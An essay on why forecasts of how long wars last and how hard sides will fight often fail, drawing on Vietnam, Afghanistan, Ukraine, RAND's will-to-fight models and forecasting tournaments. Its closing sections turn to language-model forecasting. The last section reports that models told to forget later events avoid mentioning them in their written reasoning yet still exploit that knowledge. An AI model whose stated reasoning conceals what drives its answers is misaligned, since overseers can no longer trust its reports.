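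A long war shows resolve only if the losses are heavy. Clauset and colleagues cite the war between Ethiopia's government and the Oromo Liberation Front, which by 2008 had gone on for 25 years and killed an estimated 650 people. Neither side needed much resolve to keep fighting at that rate. The Chinese civil war, by contrast, killed over a million people in four years.

### Forecasting one war with a model

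Bennett and Stam's model is the best-known attempt to go beyond averages. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009) corrected errors in the accuracy figures they had originally reported and proposed a fairer measure, the share of a naive forecast's error that the model removes. If guessing the same typical length for every war misses by ten months on average and the model misses by seven, the model has removed 30% of the error. After the corrections, the model still did significantly better than the naive forecast, but this measures its fit to past wars, which is an easier test than predicting a new one.

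To use the model, a forecaster has to specify how each side will fight. This was difficult when Bennett and Stam applied it to the 2003 Iraq war in a 2006 article. The model would forecast a much longer war if Iraqis fought as guerrillas in the cities than if their army met the Americans in open country. Whether Iraqis would take up guerrilla war after their army had lost was itself largely a question about resolve, so the forecaster had to answer the hardest part before the model could help. Grading the forecast is awkward for the same reason, because someone has to decide whether the war that began in March 2003 ended that spring or years later.

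The Dupuy Institute, a private organisation that studies combat statistics, took a simpler approach to the same war. In August 2004 it signed a four-month contract with the US Army to estimate future American casualties. Its *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2016) describes the method as a comparison with 28 past insurgencies. The institute also forecast how long the war would last. The insurgency was more than a year old when the contract was signed, so the institute knew what kind of war it was forecasting, which nobody in Washington had known for certain before the invasion.

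The Dupuy Institute (2021) counts itself "three-for-three" in its predictions, for the Gulf War of 1990–91, the 1995 deployment to Bosnia, and Iraq. Three forecasts are too few to separate skill from luck. An organisation that was right 60% of the time would get all three right about one time in five.

### Predictions of short wars

1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025), an encyclopedia article, reports that historians now doubt much of the story that Europeans marched off in August 1914 expecting to be home by Christmas. That story is the usual example of a mistaken short-war prediction. Lord Kitchener, the famous British soldier, said the war would last at least three years. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, had written before 1914 that modern wars would absorb all of a nation's resources. The phrase about Christmas spread in Britain as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted.

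The old story had some basis. In the same article, the historian Becker writes that every future belligerent planned for a rapid conflict that one or two battles would decide. But a general who expects to lose a long war will plan for a short one, even if he thinks a short war is unlikely. The plans therefore show what the generals needed to happen, and their private estimates may have been more pessimistic.

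Korea is a better-documented case. In *Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War*, a RAND study, Evans (2023) describes how nearly every government in the war misjudged another's resolve. North Korea and the Soviet Union expected to conquer the South quickly in June 1950 because they thought the United States would stay out. The Americans intervened within days, believing that a swift and forceful response would persuade the Soviets to back down. In September Chinese field commanders judged American soldiers irresolute and mentally weak, and that autumn Washington dismissed China's threats to enter the war as a bluff. By the end of the year the armies were roughly where they had started. The war lasted until July 1953 and killed more than 1.5 million combatants.

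On 7 February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told American troops in Italy that the war could last six days or six weeks, and that he doubted it would last six months. Baghdad fell three weeks after the invasion began, but American forces stayed until the end of 2011. Rumsfeld was right about the invasion, but his forecast left out the war that followed. Green and Armstrong (2005), in *The War in Iraq*, describe the dispute over forecasts like his. Some people thought that no reasonable person would have been so optimistic about how Iraqis would receive the troops, while others thought that the outcome seemed obvious only in hindsight. A dated quotation helps keep hindsight from distorting our memory of what Rumsfeld predicted, but it doesn't show what a careful person should have predicted at the time.

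The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* cites the Crimean, Boer and Afghan wars to argue that quick, decisive victories are the exception. It gives the Spanish-American and Austro-Prussian wars as examples of wars that did end quickly. The essay is too pessimistic about length, because half of the wars between states ended within 139 days. But it may well be right that quick, decisive victories are rare, since a short war can end in a draw or a truce.

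A short war is therefore a sensible first guess for a war between states, much as Mueller found it sensible to guess from the casualty record that there was a breaking point in Vietnam. The mistake is usually being too confident in that guess. About a third of the listed wars ended within 74 days. Suppose one official always gives a 90% chance that a new war will end in that time, and another always gives 33%. Over many wars, the first would average a Brier score of 0.55 and the second 0.22, where lower is better.

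### Whether anyone has counted

These cases are famous because the forecasts failed. A fair count would record what each side expected before every war, including the wars that were short as expected. The closest is Evans's study, which compares key predictions with events for ten great-power wars, from the Crimean War of 1853 to Korea. According to RAND's summary, predictions about length, intensity and who would take part "have often been incorrect". Evans lists misjudging the parties' will to fight a long war as one source of error. Ten selected wars can't show how often such predictions fail in general, though, and great powers may misjudge one another differently from smaller states.

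In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) examined a larger collection of cases, 88 uses of force between states since 1945, and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. He counted errors about an opponent's capability, resolve and intentions, and about whether force would achieve anything, so his count can include governments that correctly predicted how long the fighting would last. Almost every failed war on his list involved a serious miscalculation, but he judged each case knowing how it had ended, and a historian who knows that a war failed will look harder for miscalculations.

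Two other databases record who won wars, but not how long the winners had expected to fight. Lebow's earlier work found that states starting wars since 1648 had won only about half of them militarily and had achieved their political goals in about a quarter. Lindley and Schildkraut, who built their database to test whether war is rational, found that initiators won more than 70% of the time before 1900. The two databases cover different wars and periods.

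Even a complete count would make forecasters look more optimistic than they are. Governments that expect a long and costly war often decide not to fight, so their forecasts are never tested, and the wars that do happen are disproportionately ones that somebody was too hopeful about. Leaders also have reasons to promise the public a short war whatever they privately believe, so a count of public statements would partly measure what leaders wanted the public to think.

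### Forecasters with scores

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided these problems by asking experts for probabilities on questions he had set. He began in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 82,000 estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. The experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

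Tetlock's questions covered elections, economies and conflicts, and his main results pool them, so they do not show how well the experts predicted the length of wars. If simple rules beat experts in general, a table of past wars like the one above would probably beat most experts at predicting when a war will end, but that is an extrapolation.

He then looked for people who could do better. In 2010 the US government launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, in which research teams competed to forecast world events most accurately. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them, put some in teams and combined their estimates. It called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, repeats the claim that the project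 was more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information, but he cites earlier work and did not test it. The project's success also came partly from combining forecasts, so it does not show that the average volunteer was a better judge than the average analyst.

Martin reanalysed 694,442 of the project's forecasts, which 9,480 people had made on 303 yes-or-no questions. One asked whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. He combined the forecasts in three steps:

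1. Keep the most recent 72% of the forecasts on a question.
2. Average them, giving more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often.
3. Push the average away from 50%, so that 70% becomes 78% and 90% becomes 96%.

The last step makes sense when each person knows something different, because the crowd then has better grounds for confidence than any one member. A combined forecast picked at random from the questions that resolved yes was higher than one picked at random from the questions that resolved no 98.5% of the time. Martin expected statistical models that used more information about the forecasters to do better, but none did. The score somewhat overstates the crowd's accuracy, because many of the forecasts came shortly before a question closed, when the answer was often already visible.

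The third step makes a forecast worse when everyone shares the same mistake. If a crowd in February 2022 had put the chance of Kyiv falling within weeks at 80%, because its members had all read the same few specialists, the adjustment would have raised the forecast to 89% and worsened the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.79. Estimates of an opponent's resolve are especially prone to shared mistakes, since most outsiders infer them from the same public facts about armies and money. The tournament's record over hundreds of varied questions is little reason to expect the method to work when nearly everybody holds the same bad assumption.

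Like Tetlock's scores, ACE's pooled scores don't separate questions about wars from other questions, and the tournament ended years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Since 2022, the public platforms that grew out of this research, such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, have asked users when particular wars will end. Forecasters can score well on these questions without much difficulty, and their scores are easily misread.

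Suppose a platform asks every three months whether a civil war in its sixth year will end before the question is asked again. If the yearly rate is 9%, the chance is about 2.3% each time. Someone who knows nothing about the country and always says 2% will average a Brier score of about 0.02, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Someone who follows every round of peace talks and says 30% each time will average about 0.10. A forecaster must beat the constant 2% forecast to show skill at predicting the ends of wars, and a platform's average score across all subjects cannot show whether anyone did.

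## Why the same errors recur

Washington and Moscow both underestimated how long Kyiv would fight, and American officials had made the same mistake about Hanoi and the Taliban. But American officials also expected the Afghan army to hold for months or years, and it collapsed within days. The US-trained Iraqi army similarly collapsed in Ramadi in 2015, where, according to the Washington Examiner, Defense Secretary Ash Carter said it had "vastly outnumbered" the enemy and failed to fight. An explanation has to account for both underestimates and overestimates of resolve.

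Researchers and officials have offered seven main explanations. Each fits some of the wars better than others, and two suggest that forecasters are better than their record indicates.

### Counting what can be counted

Analysts can count soldiers and tanks but have no unit for willingness to fight, so their estimates tend to rest mostly on the numbers. In July 2021 President Biden compared 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops with "something like 75,000 Taliban". According to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado (2022), Sue Gordon, a former deputy head of American intelligence, said analysts may have relied too much on counting Russia's military and cyber tools.

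In experiments on judging resolve, people who had no war to forecast relied on capabilities in the same way. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) varied countries' features at random in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* and found that respondents thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision-makers. That belief would have helped an analyst judging Hanoi but misled one judging Kyiv. Foreign observers also draw on a leader's choices at home, according to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*. Americans who thought Volodymyr Zelensky untested in a crisis had little besides those choices to go on.

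The explanation fits Afghanistan and Ukraine well, but Vietnam only in part. American commanders trusted the body count too much, but the CIA counted the young men who turned 18 in the North each year to show that attrition could not exhaust Hanoi's supply of soldiers. Jonathan Schroden's analysis of Afghanistan was better than most because he counted more carefully, leaving out the soldiers who would never face the Taliban.

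Qualitative evidence may mislead analysts too. Brian Jenkins of RAND recalls that its analysts interviewed Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and overestimated how much American air power was hurting Viet Cong morale. Most of the analysts made this mistake even though the interviews were better evidence than a list of weapons. One dissenter thought the Viet Cong unlikely to yield to any pressure the United States could apply.

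### Assuming the opponent values what we would

An analyst who doesn't know what an opponent wants may assume it wants what he would want in its position. Intelligence officers call this mirror-imaging. Walt Rostow, for example, believed that Hanoi would give up the war to protect its new factories. In late 2021, many experts likewise believed that the consequences of invading Ukraine would deter Putin.

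Afghanistan is harder to fit into this pattern. Americans may have expected Afghan soldiers to defend their capital because American soldiers would have defended theirs. Mirror-imaging can therefore explain overestimates of resolve as easily as underestimates, which is a weakness because the explanation seldom helps forecasters predict which way their next forecast will be wrong.

Officials may also misidentify their mistake. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, distinguishes misjudging another state's motives from misjudging the situation it faces. He writes that when a state does something unwelcome, officials usually conclude that they misread its motives. He thought it worth investigating whether misreading the situation is the more common cause. Some of the cases here support that possibility. An analyst could have known exactly how much an Afghan sergeant cared about his country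 and still wrongly expected him to fight, because the analyst didn't know that the sergeant's base had no water and that the next base was negotiating with the Taliban.

### Reasons to bluff

Leaders who would give up easily have reason to say they won't. Fearon explores the consequences in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the standard account of how governments that reason well can still go to war. He imagines two states dividing $100. In a war, each would have a 50% chance of winning it all, and fighting would cost each of them $20, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, and Fearon asks why they would ever fight.

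Part of his answer is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't. Suppose Lowland and Upland, the countries in the earlier valley war, are dividing the $100, and that fighting costs Upland $10 if it is resolute and $40 if it isn't. War is then worth $40 to a resolute Upland and $10 to an irresolute one. Lowland can offer $40, which Upland will accept either way, and keep $60. Or it can offer $10 and keep $90 if Upland is irresolute, but a resolute Upland will refuse and fight a war worth $30 to Lowland. If Lowland thinks Upland is 70% likely to be irresolute, the $10 offer is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = $72 on average. That is more than the certain $60, so Lowland offers $10 and gets a war three times in ten.

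Upland can't prevent this by talking. An irresolute Upland that passed for a resolute one would get $40 instead of $10, so both kinds of government would claim to be resolute and Lowland would learn nothing from the claim. Lowland can learn much only from an action that an irresolute government would find too expensive.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes cases in which a resolute government hides its determination because announcing it would make the other side prepare for war. An observer therefore can't assume that a quiet government lacks resolve.

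In Vietnam, Ho Chi Minh and Lyndon Johnson each promised to outlast the other, and their words didn't show which of them would. In Ukraine, Zelensky played down the danger of invasion for reasons that had little to do with bluffing Moscow, and some Americans took it as a sign of weakness. The explanation fits the Afghan army least well. Washington had paid and trained that army for years and had better access to it than a government gets to an enemy, yet still misjudged it.

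Bluffing also explains uncertainty better than it explains confident error. An analyst who knows that Upland would talk the same way whether or not it was bluffing should say there is a 70% chance that Upland will back down. Fearon's argument gives her no reason to say that it will be over in three days.

### Wars start where somebody guessed wrong

In 100 hypothetical disputes like the one over the $100, Lowland always makes the harsh offer. It is right about Upland in 70 and gets its way peacefully, while the other 30 lead to war. A historian who studied only the wars would find that Lowland had underrated its opponent every time, even though its 70% forecast was perfectly calibrated.

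Jervis points out that scholars study conflict more than peace, so they know little about how accurately governments read each other when nothing goes wrong. Gartzke (1999) goes further in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that if rational governments fight only because of what they can't know about each other, then explaining why one crisis led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

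Selection of this kind makes aggressors look foolish, and it may account for part of Putin's error, since he would probably not have invaded had he expected years of fighting. It explains Johnson's case less well, because McNamara and McNaughton gave even odds and the United States went to war anyway, so losing a war does not prove that the forecast was bad. Jervis gives a clearer example of a government choosing war despite poor odds. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chances of winning at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships, but the government thought waiting would be worse.

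Most of the forecasts about Kabul and Kyiv came from people whose guesses did not start the fighting. Washington's belief that Kyiv would fall within days did not cause the invasion, so the selection of wars cannot explain why that belief was wrong. These forecasts are subject to a different selection effect, because people remember the embarrassing ones.

### Hindsight

Jervis asks whether we should judge a government's view of its opponent by whether it proved correct or by how reasonable it was at the time. The two often differ. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, and he explained that he "knew the Germans better" than the military officials who disagreed. But Jervis doubts that Vansittart reasoned better than they did or had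 more evidence.

In hindsight, the even odds given on Vietnam look much worse than they should have in 1965, and nobody could fairly have been expected to predict that Kabul would fall in 11 days. But hindsight is a poor excuse for the forecasts about Ukraine that gave a timetable in hours, because their fault was overconfidence.

Critics accused of hindsight usually point to people who got it right beforehand. Robert Johnson's group doubted in 1964 that bombing would stop Hanoi, and the State Department's intelligence bureau was right about Ukraine. These forecasts show that the evidence allowed a better answer. They are weaker proof of skill, because with enough forecasters, somebody is likely to be right by chance. If ten offices tossed coins to answer three yes-or-no questions, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of them got all three right.

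A full list of each office's forecasts would help settle why the same errors recur, but American intelligence has struggled to keep one. *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026) describes an early attempt to check the accuracy of American estimates systematically, through "postmortems" and "validity studies". The agencies eventually abandoned the attempt. Marchio, who spent years evaluating analysis for the director of national intelligence, calls most efforts to improve analysis between 1947 and 1970 limited and intermittent.

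### Estimates that officials did not want

Sometimes the forecast is good and the people who asked for it ignore it. RAND's 2018 study of military units, which McIntyre quotes, concluded that American leaders have "misjudged, discounted, or purposefully ignored" will to fight despite convincing evidence. During the Vietnam War, John McCone sent back the gloomy draft estimate of 1963, and in 1964 nobody told the President about the doubts over bombing.

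Connable also cites CIA judgements from the same war. In 1954 the agency wrote that the Communists would not give up trying to control all of Indochina. In 1968 it wrote that North Vietnam had the will and resources to go on "for a long time", and in 1974, a year before Saigon fell, it saw no apparent reduction in Hanoi's support for the war. He calls the record from 1954 to 1974 accurate, but this overstates it, since US intelligence agencies jointly expected in October 1964 that Hanoi would probably pause under bombing.

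Connable thinks officials ignored these judgements partly because the analysts had no visible method. He writes that officials tend to treat a well-argued narrative as one more opinion. Donald Rumsfeld said in 2005 that he looked at 50, 60 or 70 metrics on Iraq and Afghanistan and came away with an impression. A visible method would probably help persuade some readers, but in 1964 officials also had the results of a formal war game, with teams and rules, and went ahead anyway.

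Yarhi-Milo offers a less cynical explanation for the gap between officials and analysts. Under her "selective attention thesis", political leaders and intelligence agencies treat different things as evidence. She tested it on British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and on American judgements of the Soviet Union under Carter and Reagan. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, often from meeting the other side, while the agencies concentrated on military inventories. She studied how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions, not how long it will fight, but a similar split there would be unsurprising. If so, an official may reject an estimate honestly, because he thinks he has seen better evidence.

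The explanation fits Ukraine badly, because officials there believed the agencies' main forecast, and it was wrong. It partly fits Afghanistan, where the agencies warned of a rapid collapse but never with high confidence. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, blames the president's decisions, not the analysis, for what went wrong over Iran.

### One kind of mistake costs the analyst more

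Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Kyiv will fall within weeks, and her superiors want a yes or no answer. Her career suffers four units of damage if she says it will hold and it falls, and one unit if she says it will fall and it holds. Saying "hold" therefore does 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units of damage on average, and saying "fall" does 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she says "fall" although she thinks Kyiv will probably hold.

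The Washington Examiner suggests that unequal punishment for different mistakes skewed forecasts about Ukraine in early 2022. Analysts had reason to be wary of predicting that the underdog might win, because the agencies were still embarrassed by their overly optimistic view of the Afghan army. In Afghanistan, the pressure had been toward optimism, since officials feared that open pessimism would itself bring down the government. Unequal punishment is therefore one of the few explanations that can account for errors in opposite directions, provided that someone can say in advance which mistake will hurt more.

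Nobody seems to have shown that it changed an estimate, though. Much of the overconfidence about Russia also came from think tanks and journalists, who had no part in the Afghan estimates. Some of that overconfidence dates from years before Kabul fell.

Asking analysts for probabilities and scoring them would reduce the problem. Under a Brier score, where lower is better, an analyst who believes the probability is 30% expects to score 0.21 if she reports 30% and 0.46 if she inflates it to 80%, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

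### One tendency behind all three wars?

The earlier cases contain at least eight misjudgements of somebody's resolve. They are easier to compare side by side.

| Who judged whom | Error | Judged side's strength on paper | Relation to the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington on North Vietnam | Underrated | Weaker | Enemy |
| CIA on the American public, 1966 | Overrated | Stronger | Own side |
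| Washington on the Taliban | Underrated | Weaker | Enemy |
| Washington on the Afghan army | Overrated | Stronger | Ally |
| Ashraf Ghani on the United States | Overrated | Stronger | Ally |
| Washington on Ukraine | Underrated | Weaker | Friend |
| Moscow on Ukraine | Underrated | Weaker | Enemy |
| Western forecasters on Russia | Underrated | Stronger | Adversary |

Two explanations each fit seven of the eight cases. People may overrate their friends' resolve and underrate their enemies', though Washington's view of Ukraine is an exception. Or they may assume that the side with more troops and money will hold out longer, which doesn't explain the repeated hope that Russia's resolve was about to break.

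The second rule is the better candidate. It covers the main American error in each of the three wars, whatever its direction, and it fits the experiments on judging resolve. Unlike the experiments, the eight cases were chosen because they ended in failure, so the weaker side will usually have done surprisingly well in them. Predicting that the stronger side will win may still be right more often than not, as it was in about 60% of the unequal wars that Steven Rosen studied. We therefore can't tell from the table whether forecasters rely too much on strength in general. The war with Iran in 2026 is a later test.

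Overconfidence is the other obvious explanation, but the two numerical forecasts on Vietnam gave only even odds. Forecasters also seem to base their judgments on the last case they remember. Many officials expected the Afghan army to last about as long as South Vietnam's had, and six months after Kabul fell, somebody in a briefing asked whether Zelensky was another Ghani. *Ukraine's Will to Fight*, an intelligence student's thesis, acknowledges that its author became anchored to one view of Ukraine and was surprised when the country fought back. It also finds that Ukraine's will to fight was weak at best in 2014, so a low opinion of it may once have been accurate.

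### RAND's checklists

RAND built two models to make analysts look beyond troops and weapons. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) presents the one for military units, which has 29 factors divided into 61 subfactors. They cover five levels: the individual soldier, the unit, the army, the state and society. They include whether a soldier fights for revenge, money or ideology, how good his unit's leaders are, and whether the unit receives food and ammunition in time. Corruption is a factor for the army, the state and society.

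Connable describes how an analyst would use it:

1. Gather evidence on each factor, and collect it more often for those that can change in the middle of a battle, such as supplies.
2. For a particular battle, add up to nine more factors, including terrain, fatigue, allies and the enemy's reputation.
3. Rate each factor, for instance from 1 to 20, by how far it inclines the unit to fight. He prefers scales with an even number of points because people drift to the middle of the others.
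4. Write down the evidence, the reasoning and the gaps beside each rating, then chart the ratings and explain them in a report.

The national model, from McNerney and colleagues, uses 15 variables to assess whether a government will keep fighting. Seven shape the decision directly: the stakes, the government's cohesion, its relations with its military, popular support, allies, economic leverage and military capability. Four more describe the setting, such as the type of government and how long the war has lasted. The other four can strengthen or weaken will: diplomatic engagement, messaging, economic pressure and casualties.

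A form like this would have made analysts of the Afghan army fill in the box for supplies, which their assessments tracked without connecting to morale. But it doesn't weight the factors. Connable says that no factor is necessarily more important than another, and that the unit model can explain will to fight but can't measure it. Suppose an analyst rates a garrison 15 on 27 factors and 1 on the two that cover its food and its leaders, for an average of 14. A garrison rated 12 on everything has a lower average, though it is far less likely to surrender. RAND doesn't tell analysts to average the ratings, and the chart is meant to make the two low scores obvious, but an analyst still has to decide that they outweigh the other 27.

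The published tests don't show whether the models improve forecasts. Connable and colleagues ran combat simulations with and without will to fight, and found that adding it always changed the result, sometimes by a lot. So the outcome of a simulation depends on will to fight, but the tests don't show whether the new result is closer to what would happen in a war. Hodges, Connable and colleagues describe work to build the model into military simulations, but that doesn't show whether the results are more realistic either. The Defense Intelligence Agency's framework has more than sixty factors in four groups, but the thesis that applied it to Ukraine did so after the fact.

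RAND restricts its rating forms to government staff, so agencies may have tested the models in secret. But James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, said in 2022 that he had dealt with the working group looking for better methods and that "they're not having a lot of success". He advised hedging such estimates heavily, because once fighting starts "all bets are off". Such hedging is honest, but a government deciding whether to send weapons needs to know whether the odds are nearer 20% or 60%.

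Nobody seems to have published a proper test, though one would be cheap by the standards of defence research. Two groups of analysts, one with the model and one without, would give probabilities and dates for the same dozen current conflicts, and researchers would score both groups a few years later.

Connable (2024), the lead researcher on the unit model, argued in *Russians Do Break* that wearing down Russia's army while squeezing its economy had "a good chance of succeeding if it can be sustained". The war was still going on two years later, when Novetsky (2026), in *The West Is Thinking Too Small About Ukraine's Victory*, urged Ukraine's supporters to aim higher. Connable's forecast hasn't failed, because he set no date, and if Russia never breaks, he could still say that Ukraine and its allies had not sustained the pressure.

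## How a language model can take on or correct a forecasting error

A language model trained on the public record has learned from both the articles that predicted Kyiv would fall in three days and the later ones that explained why it held. Its forecasts about resolve can resemble either, depending on the text it learned from, the news in its prompt, and any further training on people's ratings or on forecasting questions scored against actual outcomes.

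### What the training text leaves behind

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. If most writers expect the stronger army to win quickly, the model will tend to forecast the same. A model trained on text written before a war should therefore inherit the experts' error.

Training a model on text written after a war should partly correct the error, but mostly for that war. From accounts of Ukraine, a model could learn that Ukrainians fight hard or that specialists overrated Russia, and neither lesson helps much in judging another country. It could also learn that defenders generally last longer than forecasters expect, but accounts of Kabul's fall are evidence against that. And because writers dwell on opponents who held out, a model could end up overrating everyone's resolve.

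Nobody seems to have traced an error about resolve from training text into a model's forecasts. The nearest evidence is about violence in general. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. The prompt gave only the country and the dates. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 cases.

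Llama predicted a rise in deaths in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage relative to the violence they suffer, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. Deaths rose in only 53 of those cases. GPT-4o predicted no rise in all 120 cases from the four most heavily covered countries, Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five rises, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting.

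The test partly forced that result, since a prompt with only a name and a date gives a model little to tell one month from another. GPT-4o's answer was also sensible, because a forecaster who can only answer yes or no should say no every time if deaths rise in 4% of cases. Llama's answer is harder to defend, because when deaths rise in 25% of cases, always saying yes makes sense only if missing a rise is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

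Nemkova scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of yes answers that were right with the share of rises that the forecaster caught. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored 0.402 using eleven measures of recent violence and no country names. Llama scored 0.374. GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as answering yes to every question. The regression had a real but small lead, and it used recent death counts that the language models lacked. Both language models date from 2024, and their training data overlapped with the test period, which should have helped them if anything.

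A rise in deaths is also a poor measure of resolve, because deaths can rise when a side refuses to give up or when its army is falling apart.

### News in the prompt

Retrieved context can reduce an error if it contains facts that the experts missed. It can also reintroduce an error that training had corrected. In February 2022, a search for articles on Kyiv's chances would have returned many pieces quoting the same few specialists, and a model might have treated ten such articles as ten independent opinions. The next section covers an experiment on wartime prediction markets that tests something close to this.

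Retrieval generally helps on ordinary questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found large improvements even when they used only news published at least a month before each question's answer was due.

The results on conflict are mixed. When Nemkova added three months of event counts to the prompts, Llama's score fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168. The counts did not include deaths, so richer data might have helped.

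*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study now useful mainly as history, tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-2 could predict if violence in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran would escalate, ease, stay stable or be absent in the following month. Without news, GPT-4 was weak at choosing the right category in all five countries. With news summaries and recent death counts, its average error on monthly deaths fell from 176 to 97 in Iran but rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia. The largest reported gain was for Israel, but a column was probably copied by mistake, because every Israel figure for GPT-4 with news is identical to the one for Llama-2 without news.

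A model can also copy a forecast in its prompt. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. If a market underrates an opponent's resolve, a model that follows it so closely will underrate it too.

### Training on ratings and on outcomes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. A rater can't check a forecast about an event that hasn't happened, so she judges it by how convincing it sounds. Suppose that in early February 2022 one answer gave Kyiv an 80% chance of falling, citing troop numbers, and another gave 35%, citing Ukraine's new artillery brigades. A rater who had been reading the newspapers would probably have preferred the first. Training on such ratings should therefore move the model toward what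 the raters already believe, though nobody seems to have measured this for forecasts of war.

Training on outcomes could remove the error, because the reward depends on what happened rather than on what people believed. The developer collects questions that have since resolved, hides the answers, has the model give probabilities, and rewards it by a rule such as the Brier score. If stronger armies win quickly in only 40% of the wars in these questions, a model that always gives a quick win a 90% probability will score badly, and training will push its estimate towards 40%.

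Several groups have trained models to forecast general questions. Chandak and colleagues had one model write 745,000 questions from about 250,000 news articles and another check them, which left about 52,000. A small model trained on these matched much larger commercial ones on questions from May to August 2025. Training made the model worse at forecasting when the researchers left in questions that gave away their own answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions as the answers came in, and their forecasts on a common set of 500 questions improved over eight days. *Future-as-Label* (2026) used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes even more heavily than the Brier score does.

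Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained the model to search for evidence. Their model made forecasts at several dates before each event and could read only articles published by then. They separate two sources of error: failing to find the evidence that was available, and misjudging the evidence found. Before the invasion of Ukraine, analysts made the first mistake when they published almost nothing on Ukraine's army, and a model that had learned to search well might avoid it. On 230 events from March to May 2026, training cut the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626. (These questions had several possible answers, and the score adds up the errors on all of them, so guessing evenly gets 0.771.)

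The way a model is rewarded in training affects how reliable its probabilities are. A common method samples several answers to a question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by their spread. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the sampled answers cluster around 80%. Moving from 80% to 81% improves the Brier score by about 0.004 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.016 if it doesn't. Without the division, these effects balance because the event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the model stays near 80%. The division makes the gain and the loss equally large, but the gain still comes four times as often, so training pushes the forecast towards certainty. Ye and colleagues left out the division and got better probabilities. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers made a model's stated confidence less reliable.

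The main obstacle to training a model to judge resolve is the shortage of wars. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecast dates spanning seven months. Polymarket's questions lean heavily towards American politics and cryptocurrency prices, and few governments face a test of resolve in that time. A model could therefore raise its average score a good deal without changing how it judges whether a government will give up.

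### Why a forecast of February 2022 proves little

Older wars would supply more questions, but current models were trained on text describing how those wars ended. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is 1965 and asks for the probability that Hanoi will give up by 1968, and the model answers 5%. Its Brier score would be 0.0025, against 0.25 for John McNaughton's even odds, but the better score would show only that the model's training data covered the Vietnam War. Researchers call it outcome leakage when a model already has the answer to a question it is supposed to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that the resolved questions used for training may be contaminated in the same way.

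Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't fully work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on forecasting questions from tournaments, some resolved before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. The models did much better on the first group. An instruction to use only information from before 2023 should have removed that advantage, but it closed only 48% of the gap overall, with 91% on business questions and 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would make it difficult to test models on famous wars.

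The later questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers took questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell inside DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 therefore probably came from leakage.

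A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it is using knowledge of later events. When models were told to forget those events, their reasoning avoided mentioning them about 98% of the time, yet their scores still benefited. Models trained to reason at length mentioned later events least but benefited more from knowing them. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests for financial forecasting. Giving GPT-5 a historical date cut the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses a second model to search confident, correct forecasts for signs of foreknowledge, but this check looks for explicit evidence and so would miss much of the problem.

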